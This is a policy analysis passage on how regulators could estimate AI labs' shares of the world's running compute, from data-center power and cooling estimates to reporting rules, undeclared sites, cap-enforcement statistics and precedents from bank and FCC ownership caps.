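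The filings aren't a complete inventory either. The Decoder counts about 540,000 processors in them, including planned ones, and only 100,000 of these are H100s. Yet Musk's breakdown for Colossus 1 alone comes to 230,000 GPUs.

Colossus 1 also shows how a single source can mislead. Cleanview cites a May 2025 document from the local utility, which was supplying the site with 150 MW and had a request for another 150 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment alone needed 278 MW by then. On-site gas turbines could supply the rest, so an inspector with only the utility's records would have missed nearly half of the compute.

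In September 2025, images showed that workers had removed some of the chillers and were adding cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* cuts its estimate for that month from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e and restores it in November, though SpaceX presumably hadn't removed any chips. The lower figure may be right for the compute the site could run at the time, but a company could also reduce its measured compute by taking cooling equipment out of service before an inspection.

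### Amazon's buildings without fans

Amazon cools the buildings at its Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, directly with air, so the campus has no large cooling units outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work there, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on the buildings instead.

It estimates about 57 MW of IT power for each of the first 16 buildings and uses construction progress to judge when each one started running. It usually assumes that a building starts running five months after workers finish the roof.

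| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |

In an October 2025 interview, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's estimate for the seven buildings there implies about 457,000, or 9% fewer. Other accounts put the chips in more than one place; Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes nearly 500,000 spread across data centers in the United States. If that is correct, Epoch AI's figure for Indiana could be too high rather than too low.

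The buildings' start dates are as important as their power. Epoch AI treats buildings 8 to 11 as running from December 23, 2025, based on the age of their roofs and the state of their generators. If they started two weeks later, the campus had 171,000 fewer H100e running at the end of the year than estimated. That is about 1% of the world's running compute, or 14% of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. For the two newest buildings, Epoch AI also adds four months for testing and unfinished equipment.

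Those two buildings add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 754 for the others. Epoch AI seems to assume that they contain Trainium3, the chip it expects in the next buildings, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2. With Trainium2, they would add about 96,000 H100e instead of 132,000.

Epoch AI takes its power figure for the planned buildings 19 to 32 from an air-quality permit filed in May 2026. The permit helps Epoch AI estimate, long before any cooling equipment or roof is visible, that the campus will reach 1,925 MW in March 2028.

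Trackers disagree about which sites are largest. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that New Carlisle is the first campus to reach 1 GW in Epoch AI's data, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. The order also depends on whether sites are ranked by power or by compute. Colossus 2 has 36% more compute than New Carlisle, despite having less power.

### What operators have to report

Official reports could replace much of this inference, but existing reporting rules mostly concern energy. The broadest is the European Union's Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for only about 240 GB200s. A company would need more than 260 sites just below that threshold to hide 1% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

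Operators had to report first in September 2024 and then every May from 2025. They give each data center's owner and operator, location, installed IT power, floor area, water use, waste heat and renewable energy, along with the energy used by the whole site and by the IT equipment. They also report general measures of server and storage capacity and data traffic. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU but keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential.

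A regulator with access to the confidential figures could use installed IT power instead of guessing an overhead ratio. But the reports don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers or list the customers who rent the machines, and most of the largest AI campuses are in the United States.

The closest American equivalent, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, never took effect. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that had large computing clusters or planned to have them within six months. A cluster would have counted if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. The proposal also covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

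The threshold didn't specify a bit length, so it could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or about 100,000 at 16 bits. Even the higher figure is only 0.6% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. A company with many smaller or unconnected clusters could have had a large fleet without reporting any of them.

The executive order behind the proposal called for reporting each cluster's location and total computing power, which is close to the information needed to calculate an actor's share. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed", and the department doesn't appear to have finalized the proposal.

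US energy surveys have focused on power plants, utilities and broad categories of buildings. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration tried to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but it dropped the survey after the industry sued. It has since turned to pilot surveys of data centers, which also cover energy. State laws tend to deal with the grid. For example, a 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more to disclose their backup generators and any similar request elsewhere in the state. A 75 MW site could run GB200s equivalent to about 65,000 H100s.

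| Rule | Covers | Number of AI chips | Tenants | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power | Not required | Not required | In force |
| US proposal of 2024 | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Total computing power instead | Not required | Apparently never finalized |
| Texas law | New connections of at least 75 MW | Not required | Not required | In force |

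The EU form would be far more useful for measuring an actor's share of AI compute if it also listed the largest tenants and the number of each model of AI chip.

### Missing sites and unknown tenants

Public databases of AI data centers have grown quickly. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

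Adding up the sites in the database therefore doesn't give the world total. If they contained all of OpenAI's compute and 46% of the world's, a true share of 11% would look like 24%. A regulator would have to estimate the total from chip sales and use site data only for the company it was investigating.

Outside observers miss some kinds of data center more than others. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it covers the United States best. It says that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. AI chips in older data centers, or in a few rooms of a building full of ordinary servers, are also easy to miss. A lab that rents from many small clouds would therefore appear to have much less compute than a lab with the same amount in a few huge campuses.

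Even a perfect estimate of a site's power doesn't show who uses the site. After Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, satellite images from June 2026 showed no major differences from February. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2, but its exterior doesn't show how they divide it.

Some sites could noticeably change a lab's estimated share. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts a campus in Mississippi at 214,000 H100e and lists Anthropic as its user, but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Fairwater Atlanta, which had about 370,000 H100e in October 2025. Assigning all of it to one company instead of the other shifts more than 2% of the world's running compute between them.

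Ownership can also be uncertain, since the company that owns the building may not own the chips inside. Permits usually name whoever is building or operating the site, sometimes through a subsidiary, so a regulator needs contracts to find out who owns the chips.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Researchers generally expect very large data centers to be hard to hide. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists several ways to look for unauthorized ones without the owner's cooperation: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. These methods can reinforce one another, because someone who disguises a building still has to buy chips and get electricity for them. There seems to be no published test of how often they find a site whose owner is trying to hide it.

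Epoch AI's searches offer some indirect evidence. Its analysts had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but didn't have an exact address. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large cleared area, and recognized the building design from Amazon's campus in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft data centers they hadn't known about. The method also works in China. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's, or a little under 80,000 H100e.

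None of those owners tried very hard to hide, and most searches started from a news report. A company determined to hide a site could avoid the most obvious signs. SpaceX's lab built Colossus 1 inside a former appliance factory, so there was no large construction site to notice at first, although the generators and chillers were visible later. Amazon's design has no obvious cooling fans, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

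Suppose a lab wanted to hide 1% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, or 160,000 H100e. With GB200s, it would need about 132 MW of IT power and 185 MW for the whole facility. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site would cost about $5 billion. The site would be a large new customer for any electricity company, and the spending would be hard to keep out of a company's accounts.

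Ten sites of 13 MW each would be much harder to find from above than one 130 MW site, and any one of them could pass for an ordinary data center. Splitting the chips would make it harder to use them together for one training run, but it would matter less for serving models. The total cost and the number of chips would be about the same, so financial records and chip registries would probably be a better way to find the sites than satellite images.

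Hiding compute inside a declared data center would be easier still. An operator could replace old chips with new ones and report only the old ones. As long as the new servers stayed within the site's existing power and cooling, satellite images would show the same building with the same number of fans, so inspectors would have to go inside and check the chips.

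## Deciding whether an actor is over the cap

A regulator has to decide whether a company is over the cap using uncertain estimates of both the company's compute and the world total. Suppose a law had capped every company's use at 15% of the world's running compute, and the regulator had to decide whether OpenAI was over the cap at the end of 2025.

### OpenAI against a 15% cap

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The world total was about 16 million, so the central estimate of OpenAI's share is 1.74 ÷ 16, or 10.9%. Nobody has published an interval for the world total, so this example treats 12 to 20 million as a 90% interval. The low end assumes a deployment lag of two quarters, and the high end assumes no lag.

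The crudest range, 6.3% to 18.3%, comes from dividing OpenAI's low figure by the world's high one, and OpenAI's high figure by the world's low one. This range is too wide because each end requires both estimates to be badly wrong in opposite directions.

A narrower range needs two assumptions. One is that the errors are independent, so a mistake about OpenAI reveals nothing about any mistake in the world total. The other is that both errors are lognormal, which means that each estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. The spread of each estimate (the standard deviation of its natural logarithm) then follows from its interval:

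spread = ln(high end ÷ low end) ÷ 3.29

The 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in standard deviations. The spread is 0.170 for OpenAI and 0.155 for the world. For independent errors, the squares of the spreads add up:

spread of the share = √(0.170² + 0.155²) ≈ 0.231

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. Dividing and multiplying 10.9% by e^(1.645 × 0.231), or 1.46, gives an interval of 7.4% to 15.9% for OpenAI's share. The cap is 1.39 standard deviations above the central estimate, so on a bell curve there was about an 8% chance that OpenAI was over it.

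Both central estimates are a little above the midpoints that the lognormal curve implies, and using those midpoints instead lowers the chance to 7%. The definition of use matters far more. Counting the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models would raise the chance to about one in three if they added 25% to OpenAI's compute, and to nearly two in three if they added 50%, which is Epoch AI's upper bound.

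### Errors that cancel

The two errors in this example probably aren't independent. A longer deployment lag would lower both OpenAI's compute and the world total, so part of the error would cancel.

Statisticians describe such a link with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If *a* is the spread of the actor's estimate and *w* the spread of the world's, the formula becomes:

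spread of the share = √(*a*² + *w*² − 2 × *r* × *a* × *w*)

The deployment lag seems to cause at least a quarter of the variance in OpenAI's estimate, and it is the only thing that varies across the 12-to-20-million interval. That would make the correlation *r* about 0.5. OpenAI's share would then be between 8.3% and 14.2%, with a one-in-forty chance of being over the cap. Mistakes in the sales data, which the interval ignores, would weaken the correlation and widen the range again.

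Errors in Nvidia's sales work similarly for companies whose holdings analysts infer from those sales. Suppose Nvidia made 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold, and analysts overestimate its sales by 10%. The world total then appears to be 21.3 million. Three invented companies each truly own 3 million H100e, or 15%, but with different chips:

| The company's chips | Measured compute | Measured share |
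|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia | 3.3M H100e | 15.5% |
| 65% Nvidia, like the world's | 3.2M H100e | 15.0% |
| No Nvidia | 3.0M H100e | 14.1% |

If the mistake had affected only the first company's holdings and not the total, its share would have been 16.5%. Two-thirds of the error cancels. For any company, if *n* is the fraction of its compute that comes from Nvidia, *m* the same fraction for the world, and *e* the size of the overestimate, then:

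measured share = true share × (1 + *n* × *e*) ÷ (1 + *m* × *e*)

An overestimate of Nvidia's sales therefore makes the shares of Nvidia's customers look bigger and the share of a company with its own chips, such as Google, look smaller. OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from electricity, so the overestimate would raise the world total without raising OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's share would then look about 6% smaller than it was.

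Correlation also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI warns that two owners' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owner has more. Suppose Nvidia sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, one company bought 11.5% to 12.5% of them, and another bought 9.5% to 10.5%. The first company then has 1.27 to 1.88 million and the second has 1.05 to 1.58 million. These intervals overlap a good deal, but the first company has more however many Nvidia sold.

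### What audited figures would change

Suppose auditors used rental contracts to establish OpenAI's compute to within 5%, and chipmakers' reports established the world's running compute to within 10%. Both numbers are invented, and both are again 90% intervals. If the central estimates stayed the same, the results would be:

| Records | 90% interval for OpenAI's share | Chance of being over 15% |
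|---|---|---|
| Public estimates, independent errors | 7.4% to 15.9% | 8% |
| OpenAI's compute audited | 8.4% to 14.1% | 2% |
| World total audited | 8.1% to 14.6% | 4% |
| Both audited | 9.7% to 12.2% | practically zero |

Auditing either number helps, but a regulator who wants a narrow range needs both.

With public estimates, the regulator could be 95% confident that a company was over a 15% cap only if its estimated share was at least 21.9%, and 95% confident that it was under only if the estimate was below 10.3%. OpenAI's estimated share of 10.9% is just inside the range where the regulator could not reach either conclusion with that confidence. If the company's compute and the total were both audited, this range would shrink to between 13.4% and 16.8%.

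A 15% cap on a total of 16 million H100e allows a company 2.4 million. A regulator that relied on public estimates and required 95% confidence that a company was over the cap couldn't act until the company appeared to have 3.5 million. The extra 1.1 million is nearly as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

### Who bears the error

The law needs a rule for companies inside that zone. A regulator could find a violation whenever the best estimate is above the cap. It could instead require 95% confidence that the company is over, or make the company show with 95% confidence that it is under. The table gives the chance of a mistake for two hypothetical labs, one with a true share of 13% and one with 20%, using the spreads from the OpenAI example. The first figure in each pair is for public estimates and the second is for audited ones.

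| Rule | Finding if the estimate exceeds | Lab at 13% wrongly found over | Lab at 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 15% / 15% | 27% / 2% | 11% / under 0.1% |
| Regulator must be 95% confident | 21.9% / 16.8% | 1% / under 0.1% | 65% / 0.5% |
| Lab must show it is under | 10.3% / 13.4% | 85% / 32% | 0.2% / under 0.1% |

All three rules perform badly with public estimates. The best-estimate rule splits the error between the lab and the public, and it would penalize the lab at 13% about a quarter of the time. That might be tolerable if the penalty were a delay in buying more chips, but it would be hard to accept if the penalty were a forced sale.

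If the regulator must be confident that a lab is over the cap before acting, the public bears the risk of error, because most labs with a 20% share would escape action. Labs would also have a reason to keep their records private, since greater uncertainty raises the share at which the regulator can act.

Putting the burden of proof on the lab reverses that incentive. OpenAI would fail this test on public estimates, but it could open its contracts to auditors. If the auditors confirmed 1.74 million H100e to within 5%, the highest passing estimate would rise from 10.3% to 11.6%, and OpenAI would pass. But a lab can't prove anything about the rest of the world's chips, so a fair version of this rule would need the regulator to publish an official world total and accept it as exact. A lab with audited records would then pass with any share up to 14.3%.

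An official total doesn't remove the error. If the total were 10% too low, a 15% cap would really be a 13.5% cap. But the error would affect every company in the same proportion, and companies would at least know in advance how much compute they could have.

A warning band would reduce the harm from mistakes. The law could require an audit of any lab whose estimated share was above, say, 10%, and penalize only labs that the audit found to be over 15%. This rule would have triggered an audit of OpenAI for the end of 2025, which would almost certainly have cleared it. A lab audited on a false alarm would have to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy. If a lab's true share was 20%, its estimate would fall below 10%, letting it avoid an audit, only about once in a thousand times. This seems the best use of public estimates, which are accurate enough to choose which labs to audit but not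 to justify penalties.

The regulator could also average a company's share over several quarters. Averaging four quarters would halve the spread if each quarter's errors were independent, but many of them persist. A wrong guess about how Google divides its chips, for example, would probably be wrong in the same direction all year. If half of the variance came from errors that persisted, averaging would reduce the spread by only about a fifth.

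Averaging also delays a finding that an actor is over the cap. If a lab's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third a year. By the time its four-quarter average reached 15%, its current share would be 16.7%. Averaging is more useful against a company that moves chips in and out of its count around the measuring date, because it reduces the effect of one unusually low quarter.

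### The 10% limit on financial companies

The United States already has a share cap with an official total. Under the Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limit (Regulation XX)* (2014), a financial company may not complete a merger or acquisition if the resulting company's liabilities would be more than 10% of the liabilities of the whole financial sector:

share = liabilities of the resulting company ÷ official total for the sector

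The numerator has its own formula. For most banks it is:

liabilities = risk-weighted assets + deducted assets × (1 ÷ capital ratio − 1) − regulatory capital

Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Deducted assets, such as goodwill, are those a bank must subtract when calculating its capital, and the formula adds them back, multiplied by a weight. A hypothetical bank with $1,000 billion in risk-weighted assets, $20 billion in deducted assets and $160 billion in capital has a capital ratio of 16%. The weight is 5.25, so its liabilities are 1,000 + 105 − 160 = $945 billion.

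The Federal Reserve calculates the total by adding up the liabilities that the companies report as of December 31 and averaging the last two year-ends. It publishes the result by July 1, and the figure applies for a year. The Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* gives $23,638,092,854,000 for the year from July 2024, the average of about $23.92 trillion and $23.36 trillion. The figure for the year from July 2026 is about $23.85 trillion, according to Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026), so the invented bank has a share of 4.0%.

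The official figure is published without an error range, although it can't be accurate to the nearest thousand dollars. The Federal Reserve has let eleven companies use accounting methods other than the standard one, and it approved a method of estimation for the ten that are insurers. The law treats the published number as correct. A bank can therefore work out whether a deal is legal before signing it, which no AI lab could do today under a cap on compute.

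Collecting the data takes little work because regulators already had most of it. The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014), which explains the rule, describes a new form for companies that didn't already report. Companies enter a single number on the form, and the Federal Reserve estimated that this would take five hours in the first year and two hours a year after that. One commenter wanted to exclude some liabilities that seemed harmless to financial stability, such as money borrowed to build cars. The Federal Reserve refused because adjusting published accounts would involve assumptions and make the calculation less transparent. The same objection would apply if a lab asked to exclude its image models or recommender systems.

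The Federal Reserve also considered a warning band. Its draft would have required some companies to give notice before an acquisition that left them above 8%, if their acquisitions over 12 months had added more than $2 billion in liabilities. It dropped the idea after commenters argued that companies could monitor their own compliance. That argument is reasonable for banks, which know both their own liabilities and the total, but it is much weaker for compute while the total is uncertain by millions of H100e.

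The two-year average would badly overstate companies' shares of compute. The financial total barely changes from year to year, but the world's sold compute grew from about 6.7 to 20 million H100e during 2025. Under the same procedure, the official total from July 2026 to June 2027 would be the average, 13.3 million. If sales kept tripling the stock each year, the true total would be about 35 million at the start of that period and 104 million at the end. A company with 10% of the world's compute would have a measured share of 26% on the first day and 78% on the last. By the last day, even a company with a true share of 2% would exceed a 15% cap. An official compute total would need to come out every quarter, with a rule for projecting it forward to the measuring date.

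The 10% limit on banks applies only to acquisitions, so a bank that grows past it by winning customers doesn't have to shrink. This also avoids punishing a company whose share rises because the total falls. A compute cap could work similarly by blocking new purchases and rentals above the cap and leaving existing chips alone. Unlike the bank limit, it would have to cover ordinary chip orders and rental contracts, because AI companies get most of their compute that way and seldom by buying other companies.

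The rule lets the Federal Reserve approve takeovers of failing banks and small deals that add no more than $2 billion in liabilities over 12 months. It also has a general ban on evasion, and a company that breaks the limit may have to sell what it bought. When one foreign company buys another, the Federal Reserve counts only the liabilities of their US operations. A similar compute rule would work badly, because a foreign lab with most of its data centers abroad would look small.

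### The cable limit and its 30%

Even an accurate measurement of an actor's share is no use if the government can't justify the cap. In 1992, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop cable companies from becoming so large that they could unfairly keep programs from reaching viewers. The FCC barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of subscribers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the limit in *Comcast Corporation v. FCC* (2009).

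The share itself was simple: the operator's subscribers divided by all subscribers to cable or satellite television, about 96 million. The trouble was in the model behind the 30%. The FCC wanted a new channel to be able to survive even if the largest operator refused to carry it, so it calculated how much of the market the channel would need elsewhere, which it called the open field:

open field = (viewers needed to survive ÷ all subscribers) ÷ penetration rate

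cap = 100% − open field

The penetration rate is the fraction of an operator's subscribers that a typical channel reaches once the operator carries it. The FCC estimated that a channel needed 19.03 million viewers and would reach 27.42% of subscribers. Those numbers give an open field of 72%. The FCC used 70%, which gives a cap of 30%.

The result was very sensitive to the inputs. With the 50% penetration rate from the FCC's previous model and the other new figures, the open field would have been 40% and the cap 60%. The previous model had still reached a 30% cap because it assumed that the two largest operators might both refuse a channel. The court had rejected that assumption in 2001 because there was no evidence of collusion. It noted with some sarcasm that the FCC had changed its formula twice and always arrived at 30%.

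The inputs were also out of date or incomplete. The FCC had used data on channels from 1984 to 2001 to estimate how many viewers a channel needed. Satellite companies' share of subscribers had since grown from 18% to 33%, but the penetration rate left out their customers. The FCC said that accounting for satellite competition would be "quite difficult". The D.C. Circuit replied that difficulty can justify simplifying assumptions, but not ignoring a clearly relevant variable. The court was especially annoyed because it had told the FCC in 2001 to consider satellite.

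A compute regulator in the United States could face the same challenge. It would need evidence that harm begins near 15%, and would have to update that evidence as chips and competitors changed. If it derived the 15% from a model, errors in the model's inputs would matter as much as errors in measuring the share. It also couldn't leave out factors as relevant as Chinese chips or foreign clouds just because the data are poor, though a rough estimate of them might be enough.

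An actor could also challenge the cap before it is enforced. Comcast sued before the FCC enforced its limit, and all it needed to be allowed to sue was a statement from one of its executives that it would have pursued a particular deal without the cap.

### The television cap and the UHF discount

The FCC had another share cap, on television stations. No company could own stations that together reached more than 39% of the country's television households:

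reach = households in the markets where the company has stations ÷ all television households

The figures came from the ratings company Nielsen, which divides the country into markets. A station counted as reaching every household in its market, whether or not anyone watched it. The cap therefore applied to a company's potential audience, much as rated operations measure what a chip could do.

From 1941 the FCC limited the number of stations that one company could own, first to three and later to five, seven and twelve. This worked poorly because a company could put all of its stations in the biggest cities. The agency added a limit on reach in 1985 to deal with this, according to its *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that later repealed the cap. A limit on the number of AI chips has the same problem when some chips are far faster than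 others.

The new measure included a conversion factor that counted a UHF station as reaching only half of its market's households, because UHF stations had weaker coverage than VHF stations in the days of analog television. Suppose a company had UHF stations in markets with 50% of the country's households and VHF stations in markets with another 10%. Its official reach would be 25% + 10% = 35%, within the cap, although it could broadcast to 60% of households. A company with only UHF stations could reach 78% of households without exceeding the cap.

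Full-power stations finished switching to digital in June 2009, and the FCC has since said that UHF channels are at least as good as VHF for digital television. The UHF discount still remained for years. The FCC eliminated it in 2016 and restored it in 2017, as Parks Associates' *FCC Eliminates National TV Ownership Cap as Broadcasters Seek Greater Scale* (2026) notes. Opponents challenged the restoration in court, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *National TV ownership limits*. Each change altered the legal reach of every owner of UHF stations, even though no stations had been bought or sold.

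A table for converting AI chips into H100e would contain many such factors, and some would become wrong much faster. Companies that had planned their purchases around an old factor would fight to keep it. It might help if each factor expired on a set date unless the regulator renewed it, because inaction would then no longer favor the companies that benefit from an outdated factor.

The television cap also shows how much the choice of measure affects how large a company looks. In March 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau waived the cap, which limits a broadcaster's reach to 39%, so that Nexstar could buy its rival TEGNA. The bureau pointed out that Nexstar would own less than 15% of television stations, even though the merged company's reach would exceed the limit. A federal judge then halted the merger, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters’ market share cap*.

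The FCC voted two to one on August 6, 2026 to repeal the cap and will judge future mergers case by case (FCC, 2026). Commissioner Anna M. Gomez (2026) dissented, arguing that Congress had set the 39% figure and only Congress could change it. The majority argued that Congress had merely told the FCC to modify its own rule, which left the FCC free to modify it again. Lawmakers who write a compute cap should specify who may change the percentage, who may change the unit and who may grant waivers. A regulator needs to be able to revise the unit as chips change, but if it could also change the percentage, it could end the cap.

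### Shares of a company's own fleet

The closest precedent in subject is the AI diffusion rule, whose percentages applied to each company's own fleet:

share in a place = the company's AI compute there ÷ the company's AI compute everywhere

An American cloud company with trusted status and 2 million H100e would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have placed up to 500,000 outside the first tier of close allies, with at most 140,000 in any one second-tier country. Placing all 500,000 in second-tier countries would have required data centers in at least four of them.

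Because the data would have come from the company's own records, many errors would cancel. If the company overrated all of its chips by 10%, none of the percentages would change. An error in only part of the records would still matter, as would the choice of unit. If the company kept its newest chips at home and sent older ones abroad, a unit that favored new chips would make its foreign share look smaller.

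A company over one of these limits could also comply by growing elsewhere, as it could under Nvidia's 50% limit on renting to Chinese firms. That was arguably fine for the diffusion rule, which aimed to keep most of each company's compute at home. A cap meant to stop a company from becoming too large couldn't work this way, because a company with half of the world's compute could satisfy all of the percentages.

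The Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule before there was much experience with it, so the rule offers little evidence about how well companies would have measured their fleets or how often inspectors would have disagreed. But checking the limits would have required each trusted company to add up all of its AI compute, at home and abroad, in one legally defined unit. That sum is the numerator for a cap on owned compute.
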